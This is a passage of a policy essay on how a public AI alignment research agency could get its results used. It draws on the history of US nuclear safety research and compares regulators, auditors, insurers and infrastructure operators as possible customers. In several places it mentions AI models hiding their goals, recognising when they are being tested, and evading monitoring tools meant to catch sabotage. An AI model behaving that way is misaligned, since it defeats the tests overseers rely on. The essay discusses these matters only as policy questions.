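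That same month, the AEC stopped paying for experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which fuel rods had swollen and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the new limit. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account sympathetic to the critics, describes what followed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group based at MIT, joined other campaigners in challenging the rules, and the AEC agreed to hold national hearings starting in January 1972.

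The AEC's own experts did the most to weaken its case. Morris Rosen, a senior member of the licensing staff, had warned before the rules came out that nobody could predict the system's performance well enough to license reactors on that basis. The AEC moved him to an advisory job the month the hearings began. P. L. Rittenhouse, who had worked on the cancelled Oak Ridge experiments, read out the names of 28 people who shared his doubts. One member of Hanauer's task force thought the rules were too lax, and Hanauer admitted that this member understood that part of the problem better than he did.

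J. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research for the new contractor in Idaho, testified that his laboratory had to send its reports to Shaw's office before publication and had been made to cut nearly everything about what the failed tests meant for emergency cooling. Haire believed Shaw's office wanted to avoid questions from the public. Shaw accepted the word "censoring", but said he was keeping out speculation. Haire later lost his post, though officially this was not a reprisal. The contractor's president had already warned that he couldn't protect the job of anyone whose comments might "sour his relationship with the customer", meaning the AEC.

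The researchers' customer paid for evidence but did not want all of it. The public learned of the staff's doubts largely because the critics threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, and the AEC then released its internal memos. ARIA is exempt from the British equivalent of that law, so it would not face the same pressure.

The hearings took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages. The final rule, in December 1973, made modest changes, including lowering the temperature limit by 100 degrees.

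### The regulator gets its own research office

The AEC took safety research away from Shaw's division in 1973. The following year, Congress abolished the AEC, giving the development of nuclear power to one new agency and its regulation to the NRC. The law gave the NRC a research office so that it would have "an independent capability" for producing and analysing safety information, as NRC's *Role and Direction of Nuclear Regulatory Research* (2001) quotes it. The statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 5845* requires other federal agencies to provide the NRC with research services if it pays for them, so a regulator without its own laboratories could use the government's.

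LOFT finally tested emergency cooling with a nuclear core in December 1978, and the fuel stayed cooler than the official calculations had predicted. In 1988, based on this and other research, the NRC let companies replace some of its most pessimistic assumptions with more realistic ones. A customer that judges safety can therefore also save the industry money, if it is willing to fund research without knowing whom the results will help.

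But the research had concentrated on the largest possible pipe break, because the licensing rules did. The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 began with a much smaller loss of water through a stuck valve. The emergency cooling started as designed, but operators misunderstood their instruments and cut it back. Seven years later, the National Academies' *Eliminating Barriers to an Effective Program of Nuclear Safety Research* (1986) found "virtually no" research on human factors in the NRC's research budget.

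The committee also found that the research and licensing offices barely worked together. Licensing staff apparently did not read the research office's summaries or did not find them useful. The NRC had tried to bring research closer to its users by merging its research and standards offices. Standards staff then gradually replaced the research managers, and the committee thought technical competence had suffered.

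A licensing office can ask the research office for a particular study through a "user need" request. These requests tend to favour short-term work because the people making them have to decide on licences. The NRC calls this short-term work *confirmatory* research, as distinct from *anticipatory* research on problems that may come later. NRC's *Call for Anticipatory Research Projects* describes only confirmatory research as something the licensing offices may request. Planning papers from NRC (1998) also mention high-priority user need requests among the work in the research budget, so when money is short, a manager can most easily cut work that nobody has requested.

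At a 2001 briefing recorded in NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings*, the NRC's chairman said research funds had been declining for more than a decade. A panel of 17 outside experts told the NRC that year that funding was dangerously low. Nuclear companies paid for nearly all of the NRC's budget through fees, and several panel members thought taxpayers should pay for the anticipatory research instead. But the panel generally considered the balance between anticipatory and user-requested research reasonable, so user requests had not pushed out the anticipatory work. The NRC has since added a scheme for "future-focused" research, though the scheme's projects generally last three years or less.

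### Who could do this for AI?

The table gives a rough judgement of each candidate. CAISSI is the new name of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

| Possible customer | What it must or may do | Outputs it would use | Could it pay for research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | May demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines | Tests for loss of control; interpretability tools | A little |
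| Auditors under state laws | Check companies that hire them | Agreed tests and standards | No |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Check whatever the company agrees to | Agreed tests and standards | No |
| Evaluators embedded in companies | Examine unreleased models on the company's terms | Interpretability tools; control measures | Only with outside money |
| AISI | May test models that developers share | Nearly all of them | Yes |
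| CAISSI | May test models that developers share | Tests; standards | Hardly |
| Insurers | May refuse cover or charge more for it | Failure rates; control measures | Yes, once they sell enough cover |
| Power grid operators | Must keep supply reliable; may refuse to buy | Formal verification; control measures | Yes, through customers' bills |
| Hospitals | Must protect patients; may refuse to buy | Tests on their own patients; monitoring | Rarely |

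### The EU has the powers

The EU's AI Office is the closest thing to a regulator of frontier AI. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand technical documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models must address loss of control as well as misuse. This duty gives the AI Office a legal reason to want alignment research.

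The European Commission used the powers quickly. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. In some of these requests, the Commission asked developers about safety, security and independent outside evaluations. By November it was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

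The AI Office has some expertise too. Its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, works on formal verification, and The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* mentions a panel of 60 independent experts. The office also has a channel for whistleblowers, whereas the AEC's critics received leaked documents in unmarked envelopes. Its weak point is money. In 2025 it offered about €9 million for outside technical help with AI safety, including tests for loss of control, which would buy useful evaluations but not much new science.

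Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that helps them show they are following the law. The code generally calls for outside evaluation of their riskiest models, but exempts a company that looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. An alignment agency could make its research more valuable to the AI Office by developing better tests and training people to use them, so that fewer companies qualify for the exemption.

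It is unclear whether the EU will use its strongest powers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes growing pressure from the Trump administration, which has accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. If the Commission avoids conflict by asking only for paperwork, developers will mostly need lawyers, and demand for better tests will be small.

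### Auditors and the companies that pay them

Demand could also come from audits. Illinois's audit law gives AI developers a legal reason to hire auditors, and California's registry should make auditors easier to identify, although a listed auditor may not be competent. In September 2026, six American technology companies also signed a White House accord that provides for an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the companies will largely police themselves.

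Auditors would want cheap, standard tests that support a clear opinion. They could adopt much of the research that someone else had paid for, but a firm that depends on audit fees is unlikely to fund two years of theory. It might even prefer an easy test to a revealing one, because a developer can replace an auditor who keeps finding faults.

There is good evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how truthfully they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a different system at randomly selected plants, in which a central fund paid the auditors, officials assigned them at random, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke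 the limit for particles in smoke, when 59 per cent actually did. Auditors in the new system told the truth much more often, and their plants cut pollution.

AI audits would be harder to check than pollution audits. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, but two competent auditors could disagree about whether a model is hiding its goals. Research that made tests for hidden goals repeatable would help honest auditors and make dishonest ones easier to catch.

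Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept embedded evaluators, who could see much more than an auditor who visits once a year. They might watch how a model changes during training, which would let them use interpretability tools that outsiders can't. They would also be good judges of which tools work.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has posted resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. It pays them, gives them legal authority and reassigns them after no more than seven years so that they don't get too close to the plant's staff. Evaluators who enter an AI company by invitation would lack that authority. An alignment agency could pay some of these evaluators and ask for the right to publish general findings.

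### Government testers

AISI is already the closest to an expert customer, since it uses alignment research in its own work and can pay for more through the Alignment Project. But no British law requires developers to hand over a model or act on AISI's findings.

The American centre, CAISI, has the same problem and much less money. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, written by a policy fellow, put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year in mid-2025 and proposed an expanded version costing $67 million to $155 million. Between 40 and 60 per cent of the staff would do research, on subjects including alignment and interpretability.

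The proposal also shows why a tester may be unable to use a tool that works. Some evaluations need a model's weights, and a government can't hold those safely without computers that could withstand an attack by a foreign state, which would take years to build. Until then, CAISSI could have excellent interpretability tools but nowhere safe to use them on a closed model, except perhaps inside the company that made it.

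### Insurers

Insurers lose money when a customer's AI system causes harm, so they have a good reason to find out how often systems fail. They also have a record of paying for research. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes cars and publishes the results. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only a quarter of the car's front hits a barrier. Most of the first cars tested did badly, and manufacturers redesigned later models although no law required it.

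The market for AI insurance is still young. Specialist firms sell cover for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents, while some large insurers have excluded AI from ordinary policies. Insurers would probably pay first for data on common failures and for control measures that limit the damage. A company that could show its agents had no access to its payment system might then get a lower premium.

Insurers would have less interest in disasters. When Congress wanted private companies to build reactors in 1957, insurers would cover only $60 million of damage at each one, so the government promised up to $500 million more. An insurer with a fixed limit loses the same amount whether an accident costs ten times that limit or a thousand times. It has no financial reason to study the difference, though that may be the most important thing for an alignment agency to study.

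### Grids and hospitals

Power grid operators are attractive customers because failures are expensive and they are already held responsible for reliability. In many places they can recover approved costs through customers' bills. American utilities have pooled money for research through the Electric Power Research Institute since the early 1970s, and the NRC's expert panel wanted closer cooperation with the institute. A similar arrangement could pay for verified control software or for tests of AI agents that run power stations. The software teams in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme are looking for such users.

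Hospitals have just as much at stake but usually less money and fewer engineers. They could still contribute by testing products on their own patients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a tool that warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the University of Michigan's hospital. The tool, which hundreds of hospitals were using, missed two-thirds of cases. A teaching hospital can do such a study itself, but a small rural one would need somebody else to run it.

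European law will eventually increase this demand. The AI Act sets safety requirements for high-risk systems, including some that help run electricity supplies. The EU has postponed these requirements until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

Infrastructure operators would be good customers for assurance about one system in one place. They would have little reason to ask how training gives a model its goals, or whether the same model might behave badly elsewhere. A grid operator could solve its own problem by denying the AI access to the switches, but that would not help the model's other users.

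### Can a regulator be trusted with the agenda?

Regulators can come to share the aims of the companies they oversee, or of a government that wants those companies to grow. Separating the NRC from the promoters of nuclear power reduced this danger but did not remove it. The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2025) describes the agency's mission as protecting the public "by enabling" the use and deployment of nuclear energy. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Some supporters of nuclear power also worry about political control. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes new reactor designs, argues that keeping NRC rules out of White House review protects public trust.

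Some of the AI candidates already have mixed duties. The EU's AI Office both enforces the law and supports innovation, and CAISI must resist foreign rules that burden American technology. Neither builds AI models, so their conflict of interest is milder than the AEC's. But if an alignment agency depended on either one, embarrassing results could become unwelcome when its government wanted to help a national company. The AEC's example suggests that the right to publish matters at least as much as who appoints the regulator.

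An honest regulator could still take a narrow view of what research it needs. The National Academies committee warned against research "wholly focused on supporting existing or proposed regulations", because such research would miss the unexpected. The AI Office will naturally ask first about the risks that its law and code describe. That is a reasonable use of its budget, but another funder would have to pay for the search for dangers that no rule covers yet.

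Regulators also have trouble requiring a method before it works. The AEC could not wait years for realistic cooling tests, so it wrote its rules around the computer programs it had. An AI regulator facing a release next month would likewise have to rely on today's evaluations, even if its staff knew that models can recognise when they are being tested.

A regulator can sometimes avoid this problem by demanding a result and letting companies find the method. In 1970 Congress ordered car makers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by 90 per cent within about five years, although no company had a device ready for mass production. The deadlines slipped, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. Engineers could measure carbon monoxide at the exhaust pipe, so it was clear whether a car met the standard. Nobody can yet measure a model's goals that reliably. Until researchers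 can, a regulator could order developers to make their models safe but would struggle to tell whether they had done it.

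## How can an agency get its results used without letting users set its agenda?

No single customer would want everything an alignment agency ought to fund. An example with invented numbers shows how much an agency could lose by following one customer or by ignoring them all. The agency has enough money for two of four projects, which all cost the same. The safety value measures how much harm a project would prevent if someone used the result. The other columns give each user's chance of adopting that result.

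| Project | Safety value | Defence | Developers | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool | 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Training method that improves the product | 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Independent test for hidden goals | 8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Theory | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Suppose a defence ministry is the only possible user. A project's expected value is then its safety value multiplied by the ministry's chance of adopting it, which is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 for the tool, 1.2 for the training method, 2.4 for the test and 1.0 for the theory. An agency that picked the two projects the ministry was most likely to adopt would fund the tool and the training method, for a total of 4.4. One that ignored adoption and picked the two with the highest safety values would fund the theory and the test, for 3.4. Picking the two with the highest expected values does better than either rule, because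 it funds the tool and the test, for 5.6.

Now suppose that any of the three users may adopt a result and they decide independently. The chance that at least one adopts the tool is 1 − (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.93, so the tool is worth 4 × 0.93 = 3.7. For the test, the chance is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.83, so it is worth 6.7. Together they are worth about 10.4. The training method is worth 2.8 and the theory 2.7.

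With three users, choosing projects by safety value and ignoring adoption now works better than choosing the ministry's favourites. The two projects with the highest safety value are worth 9.4, and the ministry's favourites 6.6. An agency has good reason to listen to its only possible user, but much less reason once others might use the results.

### Users who copy each other, and results that need the right user

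Real users would not decide independently. They hire from the same universities, and a regulator might lose interest in a test after hearing that developers had found a way round it. In the extreme case, the less willing users adopt a result only when the most willing one does, so having three users is no better than having just that one. The tool and the test are then worth 4 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.7 = 8.8. They are still the best pair, but the theory falls from 2.7 to 1.0 because it now has one small chance of being adopted instead of three.

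A result's value also depends on who adopts it. A developer that uses the monitoring tool could protect millions of customers, while an army would mostly protect itself. Suppose a result has its full value if the right user adopts it and a quarter of that value if only others do. The right user is a regulator for the test and a developer for the other three results. The tool is then worth about 2.4, with 0.5 × 4 = 2 from cases where developers adopt it and 0.5 × 0.86 × 1 = 0.4 from cases where they refuse but another user adopts it. The test is worth 5.9 and the training method 2.7, so the training method narrowly replaces the tool.

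But a developer that is 90 per cent likely to adopt a method might well have invented something similar itself. If the chance of that is two in three, the agency's funding adds only a third of 2.7, or 0.9, and the tool is again the better choice.

The test for hidden goals does well in every version because the invented numbers give it a high safety value and one keen user. A real agency would not know either number. It could at least ask users what they would adopt, but it would mostly have to guess the safety value. Officials who have to defend their choices will therefore tend to rely on the adoption columns, even if they never meant to let a customer decide, and protecting the agenda partly means correcting for that tendency.

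### A voice for several users, but no veto

An agency can work with several possible adopters without letting any of them block a project. In the example, developers have the most to fear from the test for hidden goals, since it could delay their releases. If they could veto it, the best remaining pair would be the tool and the training method, worth 6.6 instead of 10.4.

The Alignment Project has 16 backers, but a selection board makes the funding decisions. ARIA has been bolder in its programme on cooling the climate, which was controversial from the start. It lets a committee of international experts see all the information about the projects, and the committee reviewed every proposal that ARIA planned to fund. The committee can't stop a project, but it can voice concerns in public at any time without asking permission. Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, told the House of Commons Science,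 Innovation and Technology Committee that ARIA did not want committees to make its decisions, because they would have to be conservative.

An alignment agency could give regulators, developers and defence ministries the same right to complain in public. This would lead to some painful arguments. Clifford, ARIA's chair, said the row over climate cooling had been "quite unpleasant" for many of its staff.

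Developers could get round the rule by withholding their models. When the Alignment Project began, City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that some researchers doubted how much voluntary coalitions could do while private companies controlled access to the most powerful systems. American testers also need the companies' consent. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that they signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An agency could weaken this informal veto by planning each project so that it can go ahead on an open model if the companies refuse access.

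### Asking users about obstacles

Users know a great deal about why they have not adopted earlier tools. A hospital may have nobody to read a monitor's warnings, and a developer may be unable to give outsiders its model's weights. An agency can ask users about these obstacles without asking them what it should study. The best evidence for this division of labour comes from the Air Force's open competitions, in which companies chose the topic but had to show that someone might need the technology.

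ARIA found it could also be too cautious about talking to outsiders. Gur had wanted to keep the agency out of politics, so its programme on brain devices began with almost no contact with regulators. He later decided this was a mistake, partly because ARIA's researchers knew things that would help regulators prepare for the technology. For the hidden-goals test, researchers who talked to a regulator early might learn what evidence it could defend in court, which they would be unlikely to guess.

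The danger is that a user will present a preference about what the agency studies as a practical obstacle to using its results. A developer might say that it can't use any safeguard that adds more than 1 per cent to its computing costs. An agency that accepted this limit would have rejected the filters in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* study, which added far more than that. The agency should record such limits and decide in each case whether to respect them.

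Advisers raise a similar problem. ARIA's advisers include the chief executive of Google DeepMind, but Gur said its advisers have no part in governance and see no confidential information. UK AISI gives the Alignment Project's advisers a larger role in guiding its research.

Staff may also favour a user they hope to work for. In September 2025 ARIA was still writing a policy for programme directors who leave to join an organisation they have funded. A waiting period would help, but would also put off some of the entrepreneurs ARIA wants to recruit.

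### Limits on partners' money

A cap on each partner's contribution keeps an agency from depending on any one of them. The Alignment Project does not appear to have a cap, and OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the project's £27 million. Under a cap of 10 per cent of the total, OpenAI could have given about £2.4 million, and the fund would have been £3.2 million smaller. With an average grant of about £450,000, it would have funded roughly seven fewer projects.

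That is a lot to give up if OpenAI's money came without influence, as the company says it did. A cap on total company funding might do as much good while giving up less. The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution, has worked this way since 1980. It gets about half its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from makers of vehicles and engines. In 2000 it confirmed a link between fine particles and early deaths that earlier research had found and industry critics had disputed.

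Companies can evade a cap by giving something other than money. Amazon Web Services provides the Alignment Project with computing, and a developer could lend staff or give early access to a model. An agency can count computing toward the cap at its market price, but access to an unreleased model has no market price and may be more useful to researchers than a grant.

### A protected share for work nobody wants yet

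Theory does badly in the example because the example counts only the three users, not the researchers who may later turn theory into a method that a developer would adopt. If the agency reserved one of its two places for theory and gave the other to the test, the total would fall from 10.4 to 9.4. That is a small loss if theory sometimes makes a later project possible.

Rothschild's surcharge of about 10 per cent was an early version of this idea, and basic research makes up about 8 per cent of DARPA's budget request for 2027. To show MPs why waiting can be worthwhile, Gur cited DARPA's funding of work on messenger RNA technology, which began some years before anyone had evidence that the technology would be useful in immunology. Its great value became clear only in the pandemic, about a decade after the work began.

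An agency could spend a protected share on small, quick grants. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, recommends using the National Science Foundation's existing schemes for this and suggests recruiting researchers for fixed terms to hand out the money. More than 10 per cent of projects in an earlier scheme of this kind were reportedly linked to transformative results.

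Nobody has good evidence on how large the protected share should be. Programme directors could spend it on ordinary projects relabelled as long-term research, or a minister could take money from it in a bad year because no user would object. It could also end up subject to the same rules as the rest of the budget. UK AISI requires every successful application to the Alignment Project to pass all five of its criteria, including one for "actionable" research. Applications to a protected share should not have to meet that criterion, and their reviewers should not also judge the applied projects.

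The share might also need to be managed outside an ARPA-style agency. Clifford told MPs that ARIA is not trying to do basic research, and that only a small part of what Britain should fund suits its short programmes. This is reasonable for ARIA, but it makes the future of AISI's grants more important.

### A separate office for transition

An agency can choose projects first and then have different staff work on getting the results used. DARPA does something like this with its Embedded Entrepreneur Initiative. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA opens solicitation to commercialize agency-funded defense technologies* describes the initiative as part of a commercial office under the agency's director, working on technologies from earlier DARPA research. DARPA gives each team an average of $310,000 to hire an experienced business person for one or two years. According to its *Transition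 & Commercialization Support Program Fact Sheet* (2025), DARPA also offers free help with transition planning to the small companies it funds through federal small-business programs.

DARPA's *Commercial Strategy* reports $1.24 billion of private investment since the agency expanded the initiative in 2018. That figure doesn't show how much the help contributed, because DARPA may have chosen teams that investors already liked.

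An alignment agency would need different people for this office, because an engineer who could fit a training method into a developer's software would often be more useful than a business executive. At DARPA's price, such help would raise the cost of an average Alignment Project grant by about half, but it could change which projects are worthwhile. If the office paid someone to turn the theory into a working method, and this raised each user's chance of adopting it from 0.1 to 0.2, the theory's expected value would rise from 2.7 to 4.9, making it worth more than the monitoring tool.

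The separation can break down without anyone ordering it. If the agency praises programme directors for their transitions, they will start choosing projects that the transition office can easily place. DARPA's director oversees both the commercial office and the program managers. An alignment agency could reduce the temptation by judging its transition office on what it does with projects already funded, and by keeping the office's forecasts away from the people who choose new ones.

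### Publishing results and explaining changes

Publishing results openly by default gives them to all users at the same time, including those who paid nothing. It also makes it harder for a customer to suppress unfavourable results, as the US Atomic Energy Commission tried to do with its cooling tests. ARIA even put the proposals and contracts for its climate cooling programme online, although the law doesn't require it to. Clifford told MPs that this was better than being subject to freedom of information law but less open in practice.

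An agency that publishes its research voluntarily can stop suddenly. The American testing centre, CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Congress began asking why in August 2026. Two former officials also told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre might soften its findings to please the technology industry, while others think closer ties to the President could bring it more money and attention. The centre might have stopped publishing simply because it has lost staff and has no permanent leader, but outsiders can't check whether that is the reason.

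Some results should not be published immediately. A new way to break a model's safeguards could help criminals before the developer fixes the problem, and developers would share fewer unreleased models if every fault became public at once. Security researchers often give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. An alignment agency could adopt a similar limit. It could also require a named official to justify any longer delay and disclose that a result exists. Officials could still evade the rule by never writing the report, so the agency should announce its studies before it knows the results.

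An agency also needs to explain changes of direction publicly, especially if it has as much freedom as ARIA. The government approved a single business case for the whole agency, so neither ARIA's department nor the Treasury approves individual programmes. Clifford said that when ARIA draws its money, the discussion is between finance teams. This protects ARIA's researchers from ministers, but it also means almost nobody outside the agency can question a change before it happens.

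ARIA explained its pivot on Safeguarded AI at length, but the Alignment Project has said less about its second round. In March 2026, according to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, applications were still due to reopen that summer. By August AISI no longer expected this and gave no reason on the website. AISI may have moved the money to its other grants, but a mathematician who had been preparing an application couldn't tell whether the budget had shrunk, a partner had withdrawn or AISI had lost interest in theory.

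Publishing reasons takes little work, but requiring them in advance would slow down quick decisions like Dalrymple's. Giving the agency a month after each decision to publish its reasons would solve that. The harder problem is that the agency could satisfy the rule with a vague reason like "evolving priorities". A useful explanation would include the evidence that changed the agency's mind and the possible users it had consulted beforehand.

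### Creating a customer

In an *advance market commitment*, a government signs a binding contract to buy a product if someone develops it, rather than looking for another buyer. Companies pay for the development, and the contract assures them of a first market (Belfer Center, 2024). In one of the first such commitments, five countries and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for a new vaccine to protect children against pneumococcal disease.

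*How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, a guide on an online forum, credits that commitment with speeding up the vaccine by about five years and saving about 700,000 lives. Those figures are hard to verify. Suitable vaccines were already in late development, so the commitment probably did more to get factories built than to encourage new science. The Belfer Center believes such commitments work best when the basic research is done, the technical milestones are clear and several companies could succeed.

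By that standard, the monitoring tool is a good candidate. A government could promise to buy one that catches 95 per cent of the sabotage its testers plant, with few false alarms. Kraprayoon suggests another candidate, secure computing environments for large training runs, and these also have clear milestones. Nobody could yet write such a contract for a test that finds hidden goals, because nobody knows how to confirm that a model has none, and theoretical work would be even harder to specify.

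A purchase commitment also gives power to whoever writes the conditions. If the conditions are too detailed, the government will repeat the Air Force's mistake of setting narrow topics, with much more money at stake. Companies could tune a tool to the planted sabotage and miss everything else, so the testers would have to keep some test cases secret and change them regularly.

Laws can create demand without the government buying anything. Clifford gave MPs the example of open banking, the British rules that made banks share customers' data securely with other firms when customers agreed. He thinks the country's successful new online banks would not exist without those rules. Similarly, a law that made developers pass an independent test would give them a reason to want a good test, or at least to find out what it measures. But legislators might require a weak test because it is the only one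 available, and developers would then have a reason to defend it against better ones.

An American law of this kind would still be difficult to pass after the elections of November 2026. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks a bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so supporters would need at least 11 Republican senators. Wiblin expects more agreement on making companies protect their models' weights from theft. Such a law would help security research first.

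### Published plans for public research

Two memos published by the Federation of American Scientists propose very different ways to organise this research in the United States. Kraprayoon's proposes a consortium, while the other would expand CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, into a much larger body, "CAISI+". The table compares them with Britain's Alignment Project, which already exists.

| | DARPA–NSF consortium | CAISI+ | Alignment Project |
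|---|---|---|---|
| Who would choose the research? | DARPA and NSF, with companies and universities | The centre's own leaders | A selection board, after reviews by a panel and some funders |
| What would companies provide? | Access to models and computing | Access to models, at first by agreement | Money and computing |
| What would they get? | Help with their own problems, early access and commercial rights | More trust in AI products | A chance to score applications |
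| Who would check its work? | Officials would publish a yearly survey of progress | Congress's auditors and the National Academies | No regular outside review announced |

The consortium would probably be best at getting results used. Companies would contribute models, and in return publicly funded researchers would work on their "deployment challenges". But this gives companies a say in research topics as well as in obstacles to using the results, and the problems they most want solved may not be the most dangerous. Kraprayoon himself says companies already have reasons to fix failures that hurt their business. Companies might also steer the consortium away from their trade secrets, as SEMATECH's members did.

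His ownership rules might also require a hospital or a small developer outside the consortium to buy a licence to use the results. Companies would keep full commercial rights, and the government could use the results for its own purposes. AI Forge avoids much of this problem by encouraging open-source licences. The consortium could easily adopt the same condition and include a share of projects that companies did not help to choose.

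CAISI+ would do its own alignment research and test models itself, so it would be an expert user of its own results. The Federation of American Scientists memo also proposes making the centre's director the principal adviser on AI risks to the President and the National Security Council, with the power to convene emergency meetings. This would make the centre hard to ignore. It could also lead the centre to postpone long-term research whenever an alarming new model appeared, and it would make the researchers depend on one politician. The recent changes at CAISI suggest that this danger is real, even though CAISI was never expanded into CAISI+.

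The memo includes good protections. Congress would authorise the centre for five years, the Government Accountability Office would review it after three, and the National Academies would examine its technical rigour. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would provide more modest legal protection. The House Science Committee approved it in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But permanent legal status won't make the centre an important customer for research while its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

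### Why one strong customer might still be better

One committed user may be worth more than several half-interested ones, although all these protections assume the opposite. A committed user can lend engineers, provide realistic tests and budget money years ahead. HACMS became more practical because Boeing's helicopter gave the researchers a real machine to protect. Users who share a tool may each wait for someone else to pay for it, as happened with Inspect Evals.

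In the example, a single customer with an 87 per cent chance of adopting the tool, and the same chance of adopting the test, would do as well as three users who decide independently. If the three tend to copy each other, the single customer would need only a 73 per cent chance of adopting each. A determined customer might well reach that level, and people who expect very powerful AI within a few years have little time to build a coalition.

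Independence doesn't guarantee boldness either. Emily Darlington, an MP who helped set up the Technology Strategy Board, told ARIA's leaders that the board's founders had also studied DARPA and tried to build in a willingness to take risks. The board is now Innovate UK, and she thought that willingness had faded. Clifford replied that ARIA's tolerance for failure is written into law. Still, a customer that badly needed an agency's research could defend it in a spending review, when nobody else might. DARPA has kept its budget through decades of changing governments partly because it serves the armed forces.

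The argument is strong, but it depends on the customer. If defence is the only user, the tool and the test are worth 5.6, and funding all four projects would raise the total only to 7.8. If developers are the only users, the best pair is the training method and the tool, worth 4.7. A regulator would be the best single customer, at 6.8, because it has the most use for the test. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real effect, which is that a customer adds most when it wants the valuable work that others avoid.

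No regulator yet has the money, expertise and legal power to serve as the agency's designated customer. If the agency chose a weaker candidate, it might find the choice hard to undo, since budgets and careers would soon depend on it. It could instead accept a strong customer for one programme at a time. For example, if the EU's AI Office committed staff and money to a test for hidden goals, the agency could reasonably let the Office decide what evidence the test must produce. The agency would still need a separate budget for theory, and the right to publish the results if the test failed.
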